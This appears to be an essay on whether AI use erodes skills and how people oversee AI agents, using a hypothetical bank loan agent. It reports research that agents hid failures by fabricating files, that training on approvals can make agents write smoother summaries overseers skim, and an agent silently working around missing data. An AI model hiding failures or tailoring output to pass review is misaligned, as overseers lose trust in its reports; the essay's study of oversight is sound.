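In another randomised trial, an ordinary chatbot helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT averaged 63.5%, against 56.3% for the others. A week later they were still 3.9 percentage points ahead, and graders rated the essays they then wrote unaided somewhat higher.

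The effects are modest. The average gain on the first test was about a third of a question out of five. All the students also came from one selective college. But the trial had more participants than Shen and Tamkin's, used the same model and time limit, and reached the opposite result, so whether people learn must depend on more than the model.

The students' goals may explain more. Contractor and Reyes told them that their main task was to learn the topic and paid them partly according to how well they did, whereas the programmers were paid a fixed sum and had to finish quickly. More than half of the students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain concepts. The students with access also spent somewhat less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which was useful preparation for a knowledge test.

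Some students had ChatGPT write for them. Their essays got higher ratings that day, but the ones they wrote a week later did not. These students were only 9% of those who used AI, probably about seven people. They chose to work this way rather than being assigned to, so the result is consistent with the idea that delegation prevents learning but does not prove it.

Trials of AI systems designed for teaching are often even more encouraging. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics students learned more, at least immediately, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutors among people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Both kinds of tutor saw which questions each student had got wrong beforehand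 and planned a lesson around them.

People can learn even when they are given the complete solution. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants. Those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT gained 17% on maths problems, while those who received no help gained less than 2%. A worked solution shows the steps as well as the result, so a learner who reads it can use the method again.

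Not every course benefits, though. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that among students learning to write mathematical proofs, those with access to AI did better on homework but no differently in exams. The Turkish pupils who got hints had roughly the same results.

All these trials used models that are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes and can finish longer jobs. More accurate answers may not change the result much. A 2026 review of many studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4, although ChatGPT-4 reasons better. But agents that work overnight could make a difference, because their users have fewer occasions to ask anything. The loan officer's recruit would get a draft in the morning without having to ask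 for the answer.

### Surveys, records and doctors

Experiments that last an hour can't show what years of using AI at work will do. Studies that follow people in ordinary life cover more time but are worse at identifying causes.

In a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin point out that surveys like this one may not capture what AI causes. The survey also relies on the workers' own impressions, and the Turkish pupils were wrong about how much they had learned. Even if the workers were right, less effort isn't always a loss. Someone who spends less effort on formatting a report may have more left for deciding what it should recommend.

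A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how often endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found precancerous growths when working without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The rate fell. This is more alarming than a student's failure to learn, because the doctors already had the skill. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational. The patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed over the same period.

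Records from learning platforms provide much larger samples. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a commercial maths platform over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with those they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it isn't a randomised trial, and according to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

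Employers may have trouble seeing such losses. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a practice site where anyone could use AI, and linked their records to supervised, in-person contests that forbid it. He distinguishes programmers who use AI in place of practice from those who use it alongside practice. Both groups can produce the same work while AI is available, but only the second keeps building skill. His findings are consistent with the second group getting into the supervised contests and the first being kept out. The bank has no such contest, and while the agent is running, the recruit's signed drafts look exactly like the officer's.

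### Calculators and patent lawyers

Some philosophers think most of this worry is misplaced, because people have always handed mental work to devices. Andy Clark, known for arguing that a notebook can become part of its owner's mind, made this argument about generative AI in 2025. He thinks it's part of human nature to think with things outside the head. Writing weakened some people's memory for long poems, and calculators made most people worse at long division, but few of us would give up writing or calculators.

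This is a good reply to anyone who treats every lost skill as damage. A student who never learns to format a bibliography has probably lost nothing of importance. It also applies to many good uses of AI at work, where people want to get something done and have no wish to become experts.

Bastani and colleagues compare ChatGPT with calculators and think it differs in two ways. It covers far more of what educated people do, and it's unreliable. The second difference is shrinking, since today's models would almost certainly get more of the study's school problems right than GPT-4 did. But unreliability matters a great deal in work such as lending, where there's no answer key.

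Clark's reply is therefore weakest for the skills people need to judge the device. You can trust a calculator without knowing long division, but you need to know something about roofers to see that three winter months are a poor sample of a roofer's income. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in the same kind of skill, finding errors in code.

It also gives little protection to skills people haven't learned yet. Most people learn some arithmetic before they rely on a calculator, so they notice if it shows 40 as the answer to 19 times 21. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from the drafts. If lending works the same way, the agent could even make the officer better at her job without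 helping the recruit improve.

Whether it is harmless to hand a task to AI also depends on why someone is doing the task. Aaron Schultz, a philosopher at Michigan State University, writes in *Why My Students Shouldn't Use AI Either* (2025) that his students typically write a draft and then ask AI to make it more professional. This would usually be sensible in an office, but Schultz wants his students to learn to choose words and check an argument's logic. They learn this largely by editing, so the AI does the work he most wants them to practise.

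### A hint-giving tutor is also a tool

The trials don't support the claim that people learn less *because* they regard AI as a tool. In the Turkish school, both chatbots were tools for learning maths, and they looked the same and used the same underlying model. Pupils couldn't see the instructions that made one of them withhold answers. Classes were randomly assigned a chatbot, so differences in pupils' attitudes are unlikely to explain why one group did worse in the exam. The difference came from how the chatbots were designed, although the trial can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the correct solutions that came with them.

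Calling the chatbot something other than a tool wouldn't have been enough, either. The plain chatbot's stated goal was to tutor a student, but it was also told to follow the student's instructions carefully, and students asked it for the answer.

Liu and colleagues describe today's AI systems as short-sighted collaborators, unlike a mentor who knows when not to help. Such a mentor is a useful standard for designers. But a human colleague who is busy or wants to be liked will also just give you the answer, and a workbook with the solutions at the back encourages you to try first even though it is only a tool.

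Several researchers who want people to think more propose better tools. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, objects to using AI as an "answer machine" that makes a recommendation and then defends it, as the loan agent does with its covering letters. He prefers tools that help before a person has reached a conclusion, for example by setting out the evidence for and against each option. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration*, compare a language model to another tool, the architect's pen. An architect thinks by drawing, looking at the result and revising it, and they want people to use AI in the same way. Neither paper tests its proposal.

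*From tool to scaffold* studied Saudi students learning to write in English, who kept logs of how they used AI and followed routines for checking what it gave them. They reported relying on it moderately and retaining authorship of their texts. Some of these results are self-reported. The title distinguishes scaffolds from tools, although a scaffold is a kind of tool.

People's attitude to AI could still do harm in a way the Turkish trial wasn't designed to detect. Someone who treats AI as a *mere* tool, caring only whether it did the job, has little reason to ask how it reached its answer. The programmers who delegated everything may have thought this way, and so may the people who typed "answer?". People in those experiments chose how to use AI, so their attitudes could have affected the results. Only a trial that gave everyone the same chatbot but varied how it was described could show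 whether they did.

The effect would probably depend on what people thought their job was. The Middlebury students also used ChatGPT as a tool, but most of them were trying to understand carbon capture or gene editing, and they asked it questions with that aim. The bank has defined the recruit's job as getting through the files. It could change this by having the agent set out an applicant's income month by month and hide its decision until the recruit had written down his own. The agent would be just as much a tool as before, but the recruit would get through far fewer than 120 files a day.

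## What does a person need in order to take part in a human-machine system?

To take part in a human-machine system, a person needs more than knowledge of the work. Suppose the recruit gets the slower job, writes down his own decision on every file before he sees the agent's, and in a few years knows lending as well as the officer does. He could still contribute nothing to the bank's decisions if the files came too fast to read or his manager didn't let him change a draft. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades studying what else a person needs, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants.

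### Symbiosis and leftovers

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) describes trying to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that he understood as soon as they were finished, and several more converting six experiments to a common measure, after which he needed only seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he hoped he wasn't typical.

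He wanted computers to take over that preparatory work. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two very different organisms that can't live without each other. A loan agent that chased missing payslips and laid out the figures would fit this model well, since it would leave the officer more time for judging applicants.

Licklider left the very unlikely cases to people, and pointed out that the probabilities of many such cases can add up to a lot. If 200 kinds of odd circumstance each turn up once in 10,000 files, one file in fifty has one, and the officer sees two or three such files a day.

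He contrasted symbiosis with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, in which people do whatever couldn't be automated. The officer's signature seems to be a leftover task of this kind. She has the job of signing because the bank needs a person's name on the letter and the agent can't supply one, not because she is good at it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how the jobs that automation leaves to people affect those who do them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators were left to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed.

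A person who takes over from an automated system needs skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An operator who has spent a year only watching may have become inexperienced again, yet has to be more skilled than usual because something has gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

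Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and can presumably sign letters without noticing what is in them.

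Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, she can't follow its work as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. When she disagrees with the computer, nobody has told her whose judgment to trust.

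Some of this doesn't apply to the bank. Unlike a reactor, a loan file can wait until morning, and the officer faces too many drafts rather than an empty screen. But her skills can fade too, and she is checking a system that the bank bought partly because it does the job better or faster than she does. That task is impossible except where she knows something the agent left out, such as the timing of roofers' income.

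The recruit is worse off. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that monitors without those skills wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for. Bainbridge's remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers found that laughable. At the bank, this might mean working on files without the agent for an hour each morning. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. Managers may be reluctant to approve that spending.

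### Why people agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes it from anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own. The officer is exposed to both because every file reaches her with a decision attached.

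Accepting most of the drafts can be reasonable. If 19 out of 20 are right, she will usually be right to sign, and any changes she makes in four minutes may do more harm than good. How much checking is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and who would bear the consequences. Here it is the roofer, who has no say in how long she spends checking.

The way a system presents its output can make the bias worse. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that medical software sold as "decision support" rarely supports deciding, and instead gives the doctor a finished conclusion that competes with her own judgment. In their example, two patients have the same readings at one moment, but one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A system that uses only those readings gives both the same prediction,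 although one patient could go home and the other will soon need intensive care.

The roofer has the same problem. In February his last three payslips could look just like those of a man whose trade is collapsing, and you could tell them apart only by looking at the rest of the year. Sokol and colleagues propose that the software show how a case is developing and help the doctor reason about it. They argue for this change without testing it in a trial, but it's easy to see how it would help in the roofer's case.

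### Forty hours of files in an eight-hour day

Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes, in which the officer reads the application, looks at the income month by month, and forms a view before she opens the draft. Reviewing 120 files this way would take 40 hours, which is five times her eight-hour day, and more training or conscientiousness wouldn't make up the difference.

But the bank can decide how she spends the 480 minutes. We can compare its options by assuming that six of the day's 120 drafts contain a serious mistake, and that she always finds the mistake if she has 20 minutes with the file.

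| What the bank does | Careful reviews per day | Mistakes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 24 files at random | 24 | 1.2 of 6 |
| Picks 24 by a warning rule that finds four of the bad drafts | 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Picks 18 by a rule that finds three, and 6 of the rest at random | 24 | about 3.2 of 6 |
| Employs five officers | 120 | 6 of 6 |

Random sampling seems almost useless to the roofer, who has a one in five chance that anybody reads his file. But over 20 working days, the officer reviews 480 files and finds about 24 mistakes. If several of them involve outdoor trades in winter, she has found a fault that the bank can fix for everyone. She also gets an unbiased estimate of how often the agent goes wrong.

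Triage means sending the officer the files most likely to be wrong. It catches more mistakes that day than sending her random files, but only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. The agent could do the flagging, and software developers already do something similar. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of developers reported using AI to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention. But an agent that treats three winter months as a fair sample of a roofer's income has no reason to flag his file. If the officer also reviews a few random files, she will catch slightly fewer mistakes that day, but she can discover what the triage rule misses.

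Using five officers would solve the problem but cost five times the wages, and the bank presumably bought the agent to avoid that expense. Shortening the review would be cheaper. If a screen showing twelve months of income cut each review from 20 minutes to eight, one officer could handle 60 files.

The bank could also divide the work by the kind of mistake. If 30 of the 120 drafts are refusals and she reads only those, she has 16 minutes for each. She would then be checking the decisions that have no other check, since the bank never finds out about a bad refusal. The roofer would benefit, but some people whose approvals she didn't read would get loans they can't afford and would have reason to complain.

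Whichever it chooses, the bank should stop putting her name on letters she hasn't had time to read.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

A software company ran something close to this experiment in June 2025, when its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

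The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By the end, the company labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Reviewers didn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment, which looks very much like the loan officer's day.

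Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair changes any more often than before. This may be partly because much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or because the automated reviewers did it just as well. That possibility is a serious challenge to the view that human review is always worth the time. But a count of undone changes includes only the faults that somebody noticed by April 2026. He and colleagues point out that review also teaches developers what is in the code, and a company could lose that knowledge for quite a while before the loss led to more repairs.

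Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so its exact effect on output is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to try them. Still, the company's chosen measure of success covered the extra output but not who was reading it, and the bank's count of closed files has the same gap.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and finds that pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. The difference disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. This may be because a few very productive people send in more code than anyone can read, rather than because reviewers generally treat AI's code more casually.

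### Does overseeing wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the problem goes deeper than a shortage of minutes. They hold that "oversight degrades the overseer", and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can review them, and keeps asking for approval.
2. The user gets tired of approving and turns to shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.
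3. Since the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next agent on them. That agent then gets better at producing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people approve even faster.

The last step goes beyond Bainbridge's account, because the control systems she described didn't learn from the operator's tiredness. It can happen without anyone intending it. If the bank's supplier trains the agent on which drafts officers sign, and officers sign whatever reads smoothly, the agent will write smoother covering letters.

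Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, which is harder to keep track of while the plan is still running. They also cite users' reports that their attention drifts, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. The comparison with search engines is the stronger part of this reply, because people's reports about their own attention are weak evidence and writing an essay doesn't involve overseeing an agent.

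Others think better explanations and records will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that a tired person skims an explanation as readily as a draft, and that no screen can shorten a shift that is too long. The loan arithmetic supports them. A better display might raise the officer's careful reviews from 24 a day to 60, but she would still need the bank to cut her quota.

The boldest objection to requiring human oversight is that well-designed agents will soon make it unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, that existing rules require oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can't be relied on to produce such agents, because users like fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less careful. This is a fair answer about present systems, but it doesn't address an agent that decides better than its overseer, who would still face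 Bainbridge's impossible task.

The slogan goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies behind it concern people who *use* AI, and the trials with students and programmers showed that the harm depends a lot on how they use it. An officer who decides every file herself before opening the agent's draft practises her trade while overseeing the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, which they call pre-commitment, along with breaks, regular work without AI, and an end to output targets that discourage careful reading, but they haven't tested the combination.

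Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This seems to contradict Bainbridge, who warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The bank could probably avoid this loss of trust by telling the officer that some drafts are tests, and which ones as soon as she has signed or rejected them. She would then still have an accurate picture of the agent's real record. She might well dislike being tested, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that managers could use the results to rate their staff.

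### Team players and powerful tools

Nearly everyone in this field wants people to be in control, but they mean different things by it. Shi and DiFranzo compared two new online communities in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026). For people who ran their own agents, control meant permissions, spending limits and a way to undo mistakes. For followers of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and humans mostly watch, it had more to do with knowing who was really speaking and whether to believe them.

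Designers divide along a different line. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need from each other when they work together:

- They agree to work toward shared goals, and say so if they have to drop out.
- Each can predict roughly what the others will do.
- Each can redirect the others when conditions change.
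- They keep up a common stock of knowledge, and repair it when it goes wrong.

Drivers on a motorway have such an agreement, mostly unspoken. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital turns on his hazard lights to warn the others that he may no longer drive as they expect.

Automation often breaks the agreement by compensating for a problem without reporting it. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the pilots suddenly have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The loan agent did something similar with the florist's missing accounts. It worked around the gap and produced a tidy draft, which gave the officer no sign that the file was unusual.

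Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the idea of a human-machine team and writes that "computers are not teammates". He criticizes an old ten-level scale on which every increase in automation takes some control away from the person. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a machine can have a lot of both. An airbag has high automation and no human control, because nobody could react in time. A piano has the reverse, which pianists prefer. A phone camera combines the two, since it sets focus and exposure by itself but shows the picture in advance and lets the user tap the face she wants sharp.

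His most instructive example is a pump for pain relief after surgery. The patient squeezes a trigger when it hurts, since only she can feel the pain. The pump then won't give another dose for several minutes, so she can't overdose. He recommends a version in which each person controls the part she can judge. Sensors help choose the dose, the patient can find out why there are limits, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps at once.

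The two schools ask for many of the same features. Both want the machine to show what it is doing and what it will do next, and both want people to be able to redirect it. Both also object to automation that people barely notice, although a good tool is supposed to go unnoticed in use. Klein and colleagues reject the advice to build such systems. Shneiderman points to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automatic control system out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. The loan agent fails by either standard, because the officer can't see which months it averaged, can't tell what it will do with a bereaved florist, and can't make it run a file again with twelve months.

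Klein and colleagues disagree with Shneiderman about how much initiative a machine should take. Klein and colleagues want an agent to notice when its human partner is struggling and to negotiate about goals. Under their approach, a loan agent might slow down when the officer's reviews became suspiciously short, or ask whether speed still mattered more than fairness in a week with many unusual files. In Shneiderman's approach, as McCarthy reports it, the person should "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". That works for a camera, but previewing the hundred steps an agent takes overnight would use up much of the time it saves. McCarthy notes that critics find the tool school's examples too simple for this reason.

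The team-player approach also has problems. Klein and colleagues admit that an agent which keeps adapting to its user becomes harder to predict. They also thought that a machine could join the agreement only as a young child or a novice might. Agents converse far better now than in 2004, but the agreement also requires them to report their failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures instead, for example by making up files, which makes them worse partners than a tool that just stops.

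Shneiderman concedes that he hasn't solved the loss of skill or the difficulty of staying alert. A third group of researchers drops both labels and measures how well the person and the machine perform together. McCarthy leans toward their methods but still finds "teammate" a useful metaphor for designers.

### Who can change the rule

Even with a perfect screen, the officer could help only one roofer at a time. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) thinks that research on human-centred AI, including Shneiderman's work on tools, focuses too much on the individual user. He wants to keep "the organization in the loop" as well. He favours practices in which specialists interpret an AI system's output together, adjust how they work and refine the rules.

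For the bank, this might be an hour a week in which the officer, an engineer and whoever answers the phones share what they know. The person on the phones has heard from four roofers. The officer knows why they are angry, and the engineer knows where the three-month average comes from and can change it to twelve. None of them could have fixed the problem alone, and the change helps every applicant with seasonal work, including those who never call.

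Herrmann also draws on older research about what makes a job worth doing. A good task includes preparing, planning, carrying out and checking, so that the worker can see it as a whole piece of work. He warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. They may have been bored, or they may have understood better than their managers what they needed to stay good at the job.

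Meetings cost money and can turn into a ritual, and staff follow new rules only as far as the rules suit their daily habits, as Herrmann himself observes. The officer also needs the authority to require a response to what she reports. If she can report the roofers' problem every week and nobody has to act on it, the meeting only adds to her workload of 120 files.

### When two do better than one

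McCarthy found few measured cases of a person and a machine together outperforming either alone, though people often assume they must and he hopes they will. In one, human chemists correctly identified compounds with certain properties about 66% of the time, a machine about 72%, and the two together about 76%. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer gave him extra work.

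The officer's table is based on the generous assumption that she never makes a draft worse. Suppose that she corrects four of the six bad drafts but spoils three of the 114 good ones. The bank ends the day with 115 right decisions instead of 114, and has paid her a day's wages for one more right decision. If she spoils five, the bank would have done better without her. More generally, the pair does better than the agent alone only when she corrects more drafts than she spoils. It does better than she would alone only when the agent prevents more of her mistakes than it causes.

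A person doesn't have to be better than the agent overall. The chemists were the weaker partner and still helped. But she does need to be right when she overrules the agent. That is likely if she knows something it doesn't, and unlikely if she is reviewing the same figures in less time.

The chemists also helped earlier in the process, using their intuition to guide which data the machine gathered, while the officer comes in after the agent has already decided what counts as evidence. The bank could have her spend half an hour before the overnight run listing the trades for which the agent should request a full year of income data. The roofer's file would then include his summer income when it reached her the next morning.

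## Does the word "tool" or "teammate" change how people check AI work and whom they blame?

A better screen or a smaller quota would cost the bank money, but renaming the agent is free. The bank could give the officer the same drafts and say they came from "an AI tool" or from Robin, the new credit colleague. If she checked Robin's drafts less carefully, or felt less responsible for the refusals she signed, the name would be the reason, because nothing else would have changed. This comparison tests the tool view more directly than most, and researchers have run several versions of it.

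Employers are already choosing between these names. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", then retreated from part of the plan after criticism. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released products for managing teams of agents since April 2026, and that advertisements present many of them as digital colleagues.

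### Alex and ALEX-3

Emma Wiles, a professor at Boston University's business school, ran the most informative of these experiments with researchers at the Boston Consulting Group. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% worked in organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). The researchers then asked managers from the survey to review identical documents containing deliberate errors, but told them different things about the author.

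Bedard et al. (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, describe the design, which they registered a few days before the experiment was due to start in January 2026. They wanted middle and senior managers from private companies who had at least two years' experience and regularly reviewed similar documents, so the job was a familiar one. Managers in human resources got documents such as job descriptions, and managers in finance got documents such as budgets. Each manager had 20 minutes to get through as many as possible of five documents. The researchers told each manager one of three things, chosen at random:

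- An AI tool had produced the drafts.
- Alex, a human employee whom the manager supervised, had produced them.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee whom the manager supervised, had produced them.

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports 813 reliable responses and no statistically significant differences between the groups overall. So there's no good evidence that the employee label made managers in general careless or that the tool label made them careful. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one.

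The label seemed to affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Among them, managers who thought they were reading an AI employee's work caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had produced it. They were also 44% more likely to ask for an additional review, and they assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI system. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports little evidence of such an effect among the other managers.

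The 16% is a relative figure, so a group of managers who would catch 50 errors under the tool label would catch 42 under the employee label. That is a substantial but not drastic loss for a change of wording.

Press coverage has mostly left out the subgroup. O'Donnell writes that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and Rogelberg also reports the drop as though it applied to everyone. The experiment gives little reason to expect the name Robin to make a loan officer careless if her bank has never put an agent on its organisation chart, but a reader of either article would expect it to affect any loan officer.

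### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each of the three descriptions. Two groups of 62 can differ quite a lot by chance, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find one with a striking result. Organisation charts don't appear in the public part of the registration, though they may well appear in the full analysis plan, which isn't public. However, error catching, requests for review and perceived accountability all changed in ways that fit a single explanation, which makes pure chance less likely, although these results came from the same people and so aren't three separate confirmations.

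The researchers could randomly assign who read about an AI employee, but not who worked for a company with AI agents on its organization chart. Even if the result is real, it suggests only that managers at such companies respond to the label. It doesn't show that adding agents to the chart would make a company's managers respond this way.

Wiles and her colleagues think the formal role is what matters, and conclude that putting an agent on the organization chart is a governance decision, not just a choice of label. This is plausible, since a manager whose company has no AI employees may read "ALEX-3, an AI employee" as a gimmick and carry on as usual, while a manager who already has one in her department takes the description seriously.

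Experience could also explain it. Managers at those companies may have learned to check agents less because the ones they worked with were usually right. The name ALEX-3 would then remind them of those agents, whereas "an AI tool" might remind them of a chatbot that once gave them a made-up statistic. In that case the officer would probably become less careful after a year of good work from Robin, wherever Robin appeared on the chart. A company could separate the two explanations by listing its agent on the charts of some randomly chosen departments and comparing how well those departments and the others catch planted errors.

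### Whose mistake was it?

Wiles explained why a label might matter when the human resources magazine HCAMag interviewed her for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. She said that if you find a mistake in your spreadsheet, you think you made it, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, you may eventually come to believe that Steve did.

One manager Krass's team interviewed works at a company with an AI agent named Kevin. Krass quotes the manager's account of what people there say after an error: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Somebody ought to find out what went wrong with the agent, but the inquiry can end there, before anyone asks who gave Kevin the task or who was supposed to read the result.

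Wiles thinks that when AI is presented as an employee, managers go from using something to delegating to someone. People who let ChatGPT draft an email will probably read it before sending it, because their own name is at the bottom. But they tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad employee, so they check an AI employee's work less closely.

The experiment can't quite confirm this explanation, because the descriptions differed in more than one way. According to HCAMag, one group heard that an AI tool *they used* had done the work, which makes the manager the author of the drafts. Another group heard that a direct report had done it, which makes the manager a supervisor of someone else's work. The direct report also had a name, ALEX-3, and the tool didn't. The drop in errors caught could come from the word "employee", from the name, or from the manager no longer being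 the author.

If authorship is what keeps people careful, calling the loan agent a tool may do very little to make the bank's officer check its drafts. She didn't choose the agent or ask it to draft the roofer's refusal, and the drafts arrive in the morning. Her name is at the bottom of the letter, but the letter isn't hers in the way that an email she started would be. A new experiment could describe the drafts to some managers as the work of "an AI tool that another department runs" and to others as the work of "an AI employee that you instructed this morning". If managers were careless with the tool's drafts and careful with the employee's, the words "tool" and "employee" would matter much less than who started the work.

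In the comparison with the human Alex, managers didn't simply treat ALEX-3 as another junior employee. In a passage introducing O'Donnell's article, the researchers write that AI employees were "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates". Krass says managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work, although the differences across the whole sample weren't significant.

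Perhaps a manager reads a junior's draft closely because she expects a beginner to make mistakes, can teach him to avoid them next time, and might have to explain her corrections to him. None of these reasons applies to ALEX-3. If so, she has less reason to check an AI employee's work than a tool's output or a junior's draft, since she doesn't regard the work as her own and doesn't feel obliged to train the AI.

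### Does a second reader make up for it?

Matthew Kropp, a senior partner at the Boston Consulting Group who worked on the study, told Rogelberg that asking a colleague to check an AI employee's work is "passing the buck" and makes more work for others. Wiles describes it as putting the work off.

But a manager who knows she has read something carelessly is right to ask for a second opinion. Whether the roofer is worse off depends on how many mistakes the two readers find between them. Krass reports that 98% of the control group wanted another review when it was free, and 45% when it cost them something. We can combine that 45% with the relative changes in the subgroup to estimate roughly what might happen at the bank. Suppose the drafts contain 100 mistakes, spread evenly, and the officer would find 50 under the tool label. Suppose also that a second reader finds half the mistakes left in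 the files he receives.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the officer finds | 50 | 42 |
| Share of files she passes on | 45% | 65% |
| Mistakes the second reader finds | 11 | 19 |
| Mistakes found in total | 61 | 61 |

On these assumptions, the bank catches just as many mistakes under either label, but the employee label takes more staff time. With 120 files a day, the officer would pass on about 78 under that label, rather than 54. If the second reader takes 20 minutes over each, the extra 24 files would fill an eight-hour day, so the bank could have to pay another salary.

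The result depends on the second reader staying alert, but he and the officer may each rely on the other to catch serious mistakes. If he found only a third of the remaining mistakes, the bank would catch about three fewer under the employee label than under the tool label. The experiment stopped when managers asked for another review, so it didn't measure how good those reviews would have been.

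### Working less hard beside a machine

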